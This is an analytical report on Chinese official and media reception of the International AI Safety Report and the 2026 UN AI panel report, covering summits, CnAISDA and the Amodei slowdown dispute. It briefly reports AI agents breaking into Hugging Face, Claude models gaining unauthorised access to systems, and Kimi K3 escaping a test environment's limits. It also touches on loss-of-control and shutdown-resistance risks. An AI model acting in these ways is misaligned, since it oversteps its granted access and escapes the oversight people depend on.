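Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI, but Fu did not dispute the report's evidence. She accepted that open-source AI carries risks but argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws, and that the secrecy of the big companies is more worrying. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open systems, though he conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. The BBC called these exchanges "heated", while the Chinese account describes the panel as serious but with some humour.

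It is hard to judge how much Fu's comments reflected Beijing's view. She is a retired vice-minister, but on the same trip she announced the creation of a Chinese network for AI safety "with government support", and she is unlikely to have done that abroad entirely on her own initiative. Her comments suggest that praising the report was acceptable in official circles, but they do not amount to an official position.

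### The launch of CnAISDA

The network, CnAISDA, launched publicly on 11 February at an official side event of the summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which helped organise the event, reported in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that more than 60 experts took part and the online audience passed 140,000. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, tied the network to Xi's 2023 Initiative.

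DigiChina lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

The organisers claimed the government's support from the start, but Concordia AI noted afterwards that no government representative had publicly endorsed the network. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed the government's backing later in 2025.

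The backing has involved little money. AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no budget or dedicated staff, whereas Singer and colleagues put the British institute's staff at over 100 and its budget at £50 million a year. Geopolitechs described CnAISDA as a loose network and suspected that the government had not yet decided what it wanted. The trade publication MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called it "semi-governmental", which seems about right.

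At the launch, CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative. Singer and colleagues reproduce a long excerpt from it in both languages. Its drafters wanted the UN to be the central platform for consultation and safety institutes to share their best practices. They also called for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and for expert panels to identify and assess global AI risks.

Bengio's report already did part of this work, but neither the excerpt nor I-AIIG's account of the event names it. Zeng and Andrew Yao helped build the network and contributed to the report, so ignorance can't be the reason. The omission more likely reflects the style of the document, which refers only in general terms to AI summits and "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" and names no report. The drafters may also have had different work in mind, since the expert panels in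 the Chinese text are for 测试评估 ("testing and evaluation"), not for reviewing the literature.

CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of British and American delegations, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

### China at the four summits

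| Summit | China's representative | Did China sign? | Is the report named? | Remark on the report by a serving Chinese official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Vice-minister Wu Zhaohui | Yes | Yes, in a separate statement by the British chair | None found |
| Seoul, May 2024 | At the ministers' session; name not found | No | Yes, in the ministerial statement | None found |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | Yes | No | None found |
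| New Delhi, February 2026 | Vice-minister Chen Jiachang | Yes | No | None found |

The closest official link between Beijing and the report dates from the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the British chair announced that the countries represented, including China, had "agreed to support the development" of the report. The wording is Britain's, and no Chinese statement to the same effect has turned up.

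China's presence at the first two summits was modest partly because the hosts limited its role. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the governments for a Bletchley session on testing models. In Seoul, the hosts invited China to the ministerial meeting but not to the leaders' session, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. France was the first host to receive a Chinese delegation led by a vice-premier.

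China sent a lower-ranking official to New Delhi. Vice-Minister Chen presented Xi's Initiative there and promoted a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, according to I-AIIG (2026). The second edition of Bengio's report was then 16 days old, but I-AIIG's account of Chen's remarks does not mention it. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and a participant quoted in the newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". That was an exaggeration, since a Tsinghua scholar had sat on one of the working groups and submitted detailed recommendations on the final documents.

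China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which does not name the report either. Two summits in a row, hosted by France and then India, left the report out of their main texts, and the United States and Britain endorsed only the second text. There is no evidence that China privately objected to naming the report, though such an objection could in theory explain both omissions. France and India had their own reasons to talk about development rather than danger.

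### Was Paris a turning point?

China's higher-ranking delegation, its signature and the launch of CnAISDA are all documented. The only evidence that they resulted from a change of mind around the time of the summit is their timing, which does not fit that explanation very well.

CnAISDA was in preparation long before the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues report that Zeng showed a slide with a nearly identical name at the UN in September 2024, and DigiChina found a website from the same month that used CnAISDA's Chinese name. In November 2024 the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten founding members did not include China. China's wish to join that network explains CnAISDA better than anything that happened in January or February 2025.

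The delegation's rank also has an older explanation. Xi had agreed a joint statement on AI with France during his visit in May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* mentioned this statement when the ministry announced Zhang's trip. Courtesy to France would explain why China sent a vice-premier to Paris and went back to sending a vice-minister a year later. Domestic policy was also changing before the summit. A national emergency plan of 25 February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, but Concordia AI traces this to a party decision of July 2024.

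DeepSeek's success probably affected the tone. It gave Fu a Chinese product to defend when she argued for open-source AI, and it gave China a commercial interest in open-source AI, which Bengio's report is wary of. But Singer and colleagues found that after R1, China also began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, even as it pushed harder for growth through AI. They point to a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks". None of this evidence connects DeepSeek to how officials handled the report.

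The change in the summit's agenda explains more. "Safety" was in the name of the Bletchley meeting, while the themes in Paris were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Geopolitechs found that many Chinese participants noticed the move from safety towards development. Some expected the safety debate to cool until scientists had stronger evidence that existential risks were imminent. A long report on risks fit this agenda less well. This is the only explanation that also accounts for the silence of France, India and the other signatories.

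The American and British refusal to sign the summit statement seems mainly to have helped Beijing promote its own proposal, and to have done nothing for Bengio's report. Gong's *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (2025), in Science and Technology Daily, drew attention to the refusal. Cao Desheng's *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (2025), in China Daily, cited analysts who thought the American absence made Xi's Initiative more relevant. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered Vance's speech by saying that China takes AI safety seriously.

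Most of the known Chinese uses of the report came after Paris. The World Internet Conference study is from November 2025, and both the China Daily article and the commentary by Liu and Yuan are from February 2026. But the first full edition was published only 12 days before the summit opened, so there was hardly any time to use it before Paris.

In July 2024 Bengio presented the interim edition's main findings at a forum that Concordia AI held during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhuang Mudi, a city official, referred to both Xi's Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration in the opening remarks. Scientists were therefore already discussing the report in China seven months before the Paris summit, at an event where officials were willing to speak.

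## Was the UN panel's 2026 report received differently in China?

Yes. Xinhua covered the UN panel's preliminary report within a day, in Chinese and English, and other outlets copied the story. The only state media article found on the International AI Safety Report was in English and came out 11 days after the second edition. Chinese officials also backed the UN panel in public, though no official comment on its findings has been found. The UN's name probably explains part of the difference, but the two reports also came out in very different news conditions.

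### How alike are the two reports?

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Two of its 40 members are Chinese, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026): Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Like Bengio's International AI Safety Report, the panel's report reviews evidence and leaves policy to governments.

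The UN panel's report covers more ground than the second edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which keeps to emerging risks. It discusses farming, schools, neglected languages and child safety, and credits the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek with an important role in open-weight AI. Chinese editors therefore had more to like in the UN report, regardless of who convened the panel.

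### The first day

The first Chinese account found came from Cailian Press, a financial news service, at 00:30 Beijing time on 2 July. It quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. It also reported that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, and that people may gradually lose control of more autonomous systems. Xinhua published its English story at 01:45. The technology site IT Home followed at 09:23, adding that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 strongest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent.

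Xinhua did not publish its Chinese story until 13:00. Within an hour, Sina and Qianlong, a Beijing news site, had reposted it, and the financial outlet Yicai had run its first two paragraphs.

The Chinese story names neither Bengio nor Ressa and quotes only Guterres, who outranks them both. It keeps a warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks could have catastrophic consequences. Xinhua's editors were therefore probably not trying to hide Bengio or soften his message. Chinese readers could already find his words in the business press.

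Xinhua described the UN panel's report in both English and Chinese as giving member states a "shared evidence base" (共享的证据基础). The agency may just have been repeating the panel's press release, which uses similar wording. Still, the closest equivalent for Bengio's report is China Daily's English description of it as a "comprehensive global assessment".

These copies were easy to find, which makes it more likely that Xinhua ran no Chinese story on the February 2026 edition of Bengio's report. The inference is weaker for the January 2025 edition because older reposts are more likely to have disappeared.

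### Geneva and the Global Times commentary

The panel formally presented its report at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua called the report an important reference for the discussions. The agency's account of the panel was mostly about Song, who presented the part on management, governance and reliability. He told delegates that China was using the UN to help developing countries build AI capacity.

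Four days later Xinhua ran another roundup from Geneva, on "Chinese wisdom" (中国智慧) in AI, that did not mention the panel's report. The story was about Chinese products and foreign praise for them, so a scientific review didn't fit. Disapproval can't be the reason, because the agency had just covered the report favourably. Chinese media could easily leave out Bengio's report for the same reason.

The clearest endorsement in the Chinese press is *正视联合国预警，健全AI治理体系* (2026) ("Face up to the UN's warning and improve the system of AI governance"), a Global Times commentary that China.com.cn reposted on 13 July. Its author, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, writes that the UN report "carries no single country's position" (不带单一国家立场). No Chinese writer found so far has said the same of Bengio's report, and this reason for trust would be harder to claim for a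 report run by Britain.

The author also calls the UN report the world's first independent scientific assessment of AI, although Bengio's report had already had two full editions. This was probably carelessness rather than a snub, since Cailian Press had mentioned a similar description on the first day and the phrase was already circulating.

Much of the commentary attacks the American company Anthropic. The author accuses it of exaggerating what its Claude Mythos 5 model can do to raise its valuation, and argues that such models have no will of their own and stop when someone cuts the power. The author then cites the UN report as a warning that these limits may not last, because models are getting better at working together and improving themselves.

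The author then discusses surveillance capitalism, the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for business models that turn people's behaviour into data for sale. The author also says the report warns of anxiety and depression among digital workers. IT Home's summary refers to users' mental health, and Fudan's mentions it alongside AI companions, so the author may have stretched the text. The author does approve of the report, but uses it mainly to argue against leaving powerful models to private capital.

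Fudan's analysis, published on 6 July, is more careful and warmer. It credits the panel with moving AI governance from competing opinions towards a consensus based on evidence. It describes the earlier discussion as scattered across company reports, national regulations, standards bodies, academic papers and public opinion. Bengio's report is missing from that list, although other researchers at the same university had called its first full edition a landmark. The Fudan writers may have left it out to emphasise how new the UN process was.

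The Fudan writers also looked at the UN report's donors, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. They observe that rich countries still fund most projects meant for the Global South, and they want such support to bring shared ownership as well as an agenda. Liu and Yuan, also at Fudan, had not mentioned Britain's role when they wrote about Bengio's report in February. Whether Chinese scholars comment on Western money evidently does not depend only on whether the UN or Britain convened the report.

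### Bengio's new title

In May 2026, Tsinghua University introduced Bengio by his Turing Award and his part in IDAIS. When he spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, Chinese media introduced him by mentioning his role as co-chair of the UN panel first.

Xinhua printed a photograph of Yoshua Bengio and named him first among the four speakers, but did not quote him. It reported that all four thought rapid progress in AI brings risks and regulatory challenges. This is much less specific than *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in which he called for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI and told the Council that companies could slow down if they chose to.

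Three days later Yicai published a commentary by one of its editors, He Tao, *盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事* (2026) ("Why Gates, Altman and Musk are all worried about this"). He Tao gives Bengio's UN title, then the Turing Award, and accurately reports his argument that AI agents have done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that no country can contain the danger alone. He Tao then proposes worldwide safety rules for letting AI systems onto the market, an idea close to Bengio's licences, but presents them as a seat belt for the technology rather than a brake.

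The state broadcaster, CCTV, relied on the panel most heavily. On 27 September CCTV News ran a long report based on the panel's first thematic brief, which covered the July break-in at Hugging Face and had been published six days earlier. CCTV took its account of the incident from the brief and drew attention to the strong phrase in the brief's title, "the risk of losing human control" (丧失人类控制的风险). Loss of control is also one of the central subjects of the International AI Safety Report.

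CCTV also paraphrased Bengio as telling the Security Council that the risk of losing control was moving from theory to reality, and that visibility ahead was getting worse. The published speech includes the image of a car speeding into fog but not the wording about theory and reality, so CCTV was either paraphrasing freely or drawing on other remarks.

One of the experts CCTV interviewed was Zeng Yi, whom it introduced as a professor at Renmin University. He said that AI had learned unethical ways of solving problems from internet data, and that the agents had meant no harm but used unacceptable means. Chinese viewers thus heard about loss of control from both the chair of the International AI Safety Report and Zeng, China's nominee to it, under titles unrelated to the report.

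People's Daily's overseas edition returned to the subject on 13 October with *AI“越界”？国际社会探索设立“护栏”* (2026) ("AI 'crossing the line'? The international community explores 'guardrails'"). The article opens with the UN debates, but it is unclear whether it uses the panel's findings, so it is better evidence of interest in the debates than in the panel's science.

Bengio was speaking at the UN, so his UN title was the obvious one to use and does not show that editors were avoiding his other role. But its use makes Chinese mentions of him since July 2026 poor evidence about the International AI Safety Report. The Chinese spelling of his name also still varies, with Xinhua using 本乔 and Yicai and IT Home using 本吉奥.

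### The coverage side by side

The delays in this table run from the publication of the report concerned, except where the table gives another event.

| Coverage | Delay | Language | Prominence | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio's report** | | | | |
| Interim and first full editions | No state media coverage found | – | – | – |
| Second edition: China Daily | 11 days | English | One news story | Favourable wording, but doubtful |
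| **UN panel** | | | | |
| Xinhua, 2 July | Within a day | English and Chinese | Chinese story reposted widely | "Shared evidence base", probably from UN publicity |
| Global Times commentary, 13 July | 12 days | Chinese | Opinion piece, reposted by China.com.cn | Clear |
| Yicai commentary, 26 September | 3 days after Bengio's speech | Chinese | Signed opinion piece | Of Bengio's warning, not of the report |
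| CCTV News, 27 September | 6 days after the panel's brief | Chinese | Long report by the state broadcaster | Relies on the brief for facts |
| People's Daily overseas edition, 13 October | 15 weeks | Chinese | Long article | Unclear |

The UN panel's report had an advantage over the International AI Safety Report in the speed, language and prominence of its coverage in China, and a smaller advantage in endorsement. Only one researcher, giving an opinion in the Global Times, clearly endorsed the UN report as authoritative.

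### What Chinese officials said

China supported the panel before it had published anything. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the resolution on the panel and the Global Dialogue as a significant step forward (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). The chair's statement from the July 2026 Shanghai AI conference, which Xi attended, supports both in "playing their due roles" (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

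The statement came out more than two weeks after the panel's report and does not mention it. Other official remarks are similar. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, led China's delegation to Geneva and backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI. China Electronics News, drawing partly on the ministry's social media account, quotes nothing from him about the panel's findings. It reports that the panel's Chinese scientists spoke in Geneva and systematically publicised (体系化宣介) China's achievements in AI. That is a strange way to describe members of an independent scientific body, and it suggests that the ministry valued the panel partly as a platform for promoting Chinese AI.

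A few searches found no comment from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the panel's findings. Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, spoke about the AI divide on the day the Dialogue opened, but the ministry's summary, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), does not mention the panel or its report. At the Security Council meeting where Bengio spoke, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called for open-source AI and for humans to keep the final decision in military uses. Xinhua's summary of his speech does not mention the panel or its report either.

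Chinese officials support the panel as an institution but have yet to cite its work publicly as evidence. Their silence on the findings of Bengio's report therefore looks much more ordinary, and is unlikely to be aimed at Britain in particular.

### How much did the convenor matter?

Much of the press coverage comes from routine UN reporting. Xinhua has reporters at the UN who cover events as they happen. On 17 September it ran a full story on a Guterres press conference, and a week later Guangming Daily printed Xinhua's report on the General Assembly debate, in which Guterres mentioned the panel. Nobody at the agency has a comparable reason to follow a report run from London and Montreal. The UN also makes reporting easier. Xinhua took background from the UN's website. The panel's own site, which hosts the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, has a Chinese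 version, whereas no Chinese version of Bengio's second edition has turned up.

The UN panel's report also benefited from its timing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places a G7 summit with AI executives, the Geneva meetings and preparations for the Shanghai conference within roughly six weeks. According to I-AIIG (2026), Tsinghua's AI governance institute co-hosted an official event in Geneva on turning "shared evidence into practical action", with nearly 200 participants.

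The summer's AI incidents explain only the later coverage, because OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in in late July, weeks after Xinhua's first stories on the panel's report. By September the incident was the main subject, and CCTV used the panel's brief because it explained what had happened.

British sponsorship did not keep a report out of Guangming Daily, a central party newspaper, in the same news climate. Cao used findings from Britain's AI Security Institute there ten days after they came out. But those findings were new and concerned American failures, and a long literature review has neither advantage.

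Who convened the report matters more for officials. Backing the UN as the main channel is standing Chinese policy, so a minister can praise a UN panel without having read its report. The World Internet Conference group had likewise wanted the panel to coordinate work on frontier risks. Officials have no comparable stock language for Bengio's report, which Britain commissioned, so praising it would mean praising either its contents or its sponsor. If a third edition comes out while AI risk is still major news, Xinhua's coverage of it will be a fairer test than any evidence from 2025 or 2026.

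## Do Chinese objections to Western-led AI safety apply to this report?

Most Chinese objections to Western-led AI safety do not apply to the International AI Safety Report. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars object to rules written by a few countries and to safety arguments that protect an American lead, but the report sets no rules and recommends no policies. The complaint that developing countries have too little say fits better, because seats on the report's panel went to the governments that Britain had invited to Bletchley. No Chinese statement found so far applies any of these objections to the report, though a fuller search in Chinese could find some criticism.

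### The dispute of September 2026

The angriest Chinese response to Western talk of AI safety followed a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, and had nothing to do with Bengio. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable.

Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

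Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, although compliance would be hard to verify. Amodei expected companies to gain time for safety work without giving up "the United States' lead in AI", and he did not propose halting training.

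The passages on China in Amodei's AI slowdown plan drew the objections. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from Global Times, quotes his prediction that such measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had already credited export controls with defending the democracies' lead in computing power and urged the democracies not to help the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

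Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed Amodei's call to slow AI. By midday on 14 September, Global Times had responded with an editorial calling his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. It added that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", which is itself a safety argument.

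Global Times also interviewed three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain political importance and higher valuations when they portray their technology as dangerous. He still wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously.

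The foreign ministry's rebuke came at its regular briefing the same day, when spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's English-language *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese wording in Legal Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, is narrower. It refers to 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Legal Daily also reports that Guo was asked about American companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States, so he was objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat. Readers of the English alone could think he was dismissing fears about AI itself.

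Stan attributes a harsher comment to China's commerce ministry, saying it called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony". The comment does not appear in any other account we found, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

Global Times continued its coverage for several days. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, accused the leading companies of turning a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences called it a fight over who defines the industry's rules. Suspicion of Amodei's motives was not limited to China, and the newspaper also quoted a former White House official who saw the proposal as "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt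 by companies to get rules that suit them.

The two governments worked together on safety despite the quarrel. Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks later, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in November. He still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", the combination Xiang had called contradictory.

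### Rejecting a proposal and rejecting a review

Amodei runs a competitor of China's AI companies, calls a Chinese lead a grave danger and asks Washington to deny China chips. Beijing could reject his position without disputing any finding about what AI systems do. Bengio's report is a scientific review and contains no plan for China to accept or refuse, so to reject it, Beijing would have to dispute its evidence or how its writers chose that evidence.

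Chinese writers drew this distinction themselves during the dispute. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen Qingrui (2026) criticised Washington and Amodei but relied on American companies for evidence of danger. The article cites Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents, and OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Chen argues that winning the race would not protect the winner from these risks.

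Xiao Qian is another example. In April 2025, 17 months before she criticised Amodei's motives, she argued for rebuilding trust between China and the United States to "address the existential risks of AI", according to MIRI's collection of Chinese statements. TC260 released Framework 3.0, which includes a warning about self-improving AI, on the same day as Guo's rebuke.

Evidence and policy are harder to separate than this suggests. If Liu Shaoshan is right that companies have reasons to exaggerate, their test results deserve some suspicion, and so does any review that relies on them. Bengio, who chairs the report, also campaigns for policies under his own name. Nine days after Guo spoke, Bengio called for frontier AI licences at the UN Security Council. Liu Dian of Fudan University had just told Global Times that stricter testing and compliance rules would burden newcomers more than established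 companies. A critic who agreed with Liu Dian could easily come to distrust the report because Bengio chairs it, but no Chinese writer found so far has objected to it on those grounds.

### The objections and the replies

| Objection | Chinese speakers | Target | Aimed at the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few countries or companies write the rules | Fudan's AI governance centre, July 2026; Wang Peng, September 2026 | Global AI governance; American AI companies | Not found; plausible extension |
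| Safety serves export controls or protects a lead | Global Times, Xiang Ligang and Xiao Qian, September 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic and Washington | Not found; plausible only for open-weight models |
| Developing countries have too little say | China's delegation at Bletchley, November 2023 | AI governance in general | Not found; plausible extension |
| The evidence comes mainly from American laboratories and English papers | None found | – | Plausible extension only |
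| Extinction gets too much attention compared with present harms | None found | – | Plausible extension only |

Beijing has a standing objection to rules made by a few countries. The foreign ministry's 2023 initiative backed talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) sums up the aim as an equal seat where countries set the standards. The report sets no standards, which answers the objection better than China's seat on the report's panel does, since China's nominee can only advise. The report could still influence standards, because its writers decide which risks count as "emerging" and regulators may start from their list.

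The International AI Safety Report does not recommend a chip ban, so the charge that safety is a cover for export controls is hard to sustain against it. Others can still use its findings in policy arguments. Its statement that some Chinese models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, for example, could support an argument in Washington for tighter controls, or one in Beijing that the controls have failed.

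The charge of protectionism is stronger for open-weight models, where China has a commercial interest. Global Times reports that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models. The report's warning about open-weight models suits companies that keep their models closed, whether or not that was intended. But the charge is weakened by guidance from China's own TC260, which also warns about these models.

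The complaint about developing countries is the hardest to answer. At the summit where Britain commissioned the report, China asked for them to have a bigger say, though the request was about governance in general. Most countries had no chance to nominate a panel member, and China's nominee was not chosen to speak for them. The second edition's narrower scope strengthens the objection, because a government that mainly wants access to AI will find less of interest in that edition. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, the analyst Johanna Costigan writes that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained.

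No Chinese source has been found that objects to the report's reliance on American and English-language evidence. The report's coverage of Chinese models and policy would answer that objection only partly, because a review can describe China at length and still take most of its evidence about danger from elsewhere. A better answer is that Chinese institutions use foreign tools and evidence themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks in 2025, and the laboratory used software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers. CAICT has also relied on American experiments. The behaviour seen in those experiments is not limited to American models. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at the British institute, The Straits Times reported.

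The last objection, that fear of extinction crowds out present harms, is common among Western critics of AI safety, but no Chinese source is known to have raised it against this report either. CAICT came closest when it ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority, but it was not criticizing anyone else's ranking. The objection would fit the second edition better than the first, which covered bias and privacy, though the second does cover cyberattacks, which are already happening.

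Chinese regulators would also struggle to make this objection, given what they have published. The first version of TC260's framework, published in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the 2025 version's principle on loss of control to threats to human survival.

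### How outside analysts read Beijing

Some analysts take these warnings as evidence of real concern. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner, apparently of Concordia AI, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Thorbecke also finds that Chinese researchers and policymakers acknowledge the risks. She wants companies and researchers in both countries to have direct channels for sharing safety information.

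MIRI makes the longest case that China is willing to coordinate on AI risk, with quotations going back to 2023, when China's UN ambassador wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But MIRI campaigns on AI risk and selected the quotations to support that case. They are good evidence that senior Chinese figures have voiced fears about AI, and much weaker evidence of how often they do so or what they would give up to coordinate.

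The sceptics point to institutions and money. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that frontier safety came second to development and economic growth, and that CnAISDA was mainly a platform for dealing with foreigners. DeepSeek had joined the first round of Chinese safety commitments but not the second. None of the Chinese companies that signed the international Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. This assessment predates Xi's July 2026 speech, Framework 3.0 and the May 2026 guidelines that require developers to be able to block misbehaving agents. But development probably still comes before safety. China's latest five-year plan makes the spread of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent.

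Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, links the change in tone to the progress of China's AI models. Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, she argues, but now that the models are near the frontier, talking about safety helps China's claim to leadership and its sales abroad. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees the World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to win over developing countries that are tired of following other people's rules. Both motives are compatible with concern about the risks.

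Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, asks what Chinese leaders mean by "control". In Chinese AI policy the word has also covered political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She considers Xi's July speech his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal used a wider idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power. She is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

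In a Financial Times column that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, the American researcher Samm Sacks (2026) accepts that party control is central to Chinese AI regulation. She cites a September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who described AI as a weapon of "cognitive warfare" against the party. But she rejects the conclusion that China cares only about control. In the same month, a body linked to the Cyberspace Administration published a report on frontier AI risks that could pass for an American or European memo. It covers attacks on power and transport systems and catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and calls for testing before release.

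Sacks's reading fits the evidence best because it explains both kinds of document. Chen Yixin had both kinds of worry. He also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a fear Western security officials would recognise.

The words alone can't show how much Beijing would sacrifice for safety. Limits on releasing powerful Chinese open-weight models would be better evidence, because Chinese companies would lose users abroad. Media reports in the summer suggested some restrictions might be coming, but Arcesati notes that the motive could equally be fear of leaking technology.

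If Arcesati is right about the wider meaning of control, the International AI Safety Report covers only part of what Chinese officials mean by *anquan*. It could help them guard against cyberattacks or models that resist shutdown, but it would be of little use to a ministry worried about political rumours. That would limit the report's usefulness in Beijing without giving anyone there a reason to object to it.
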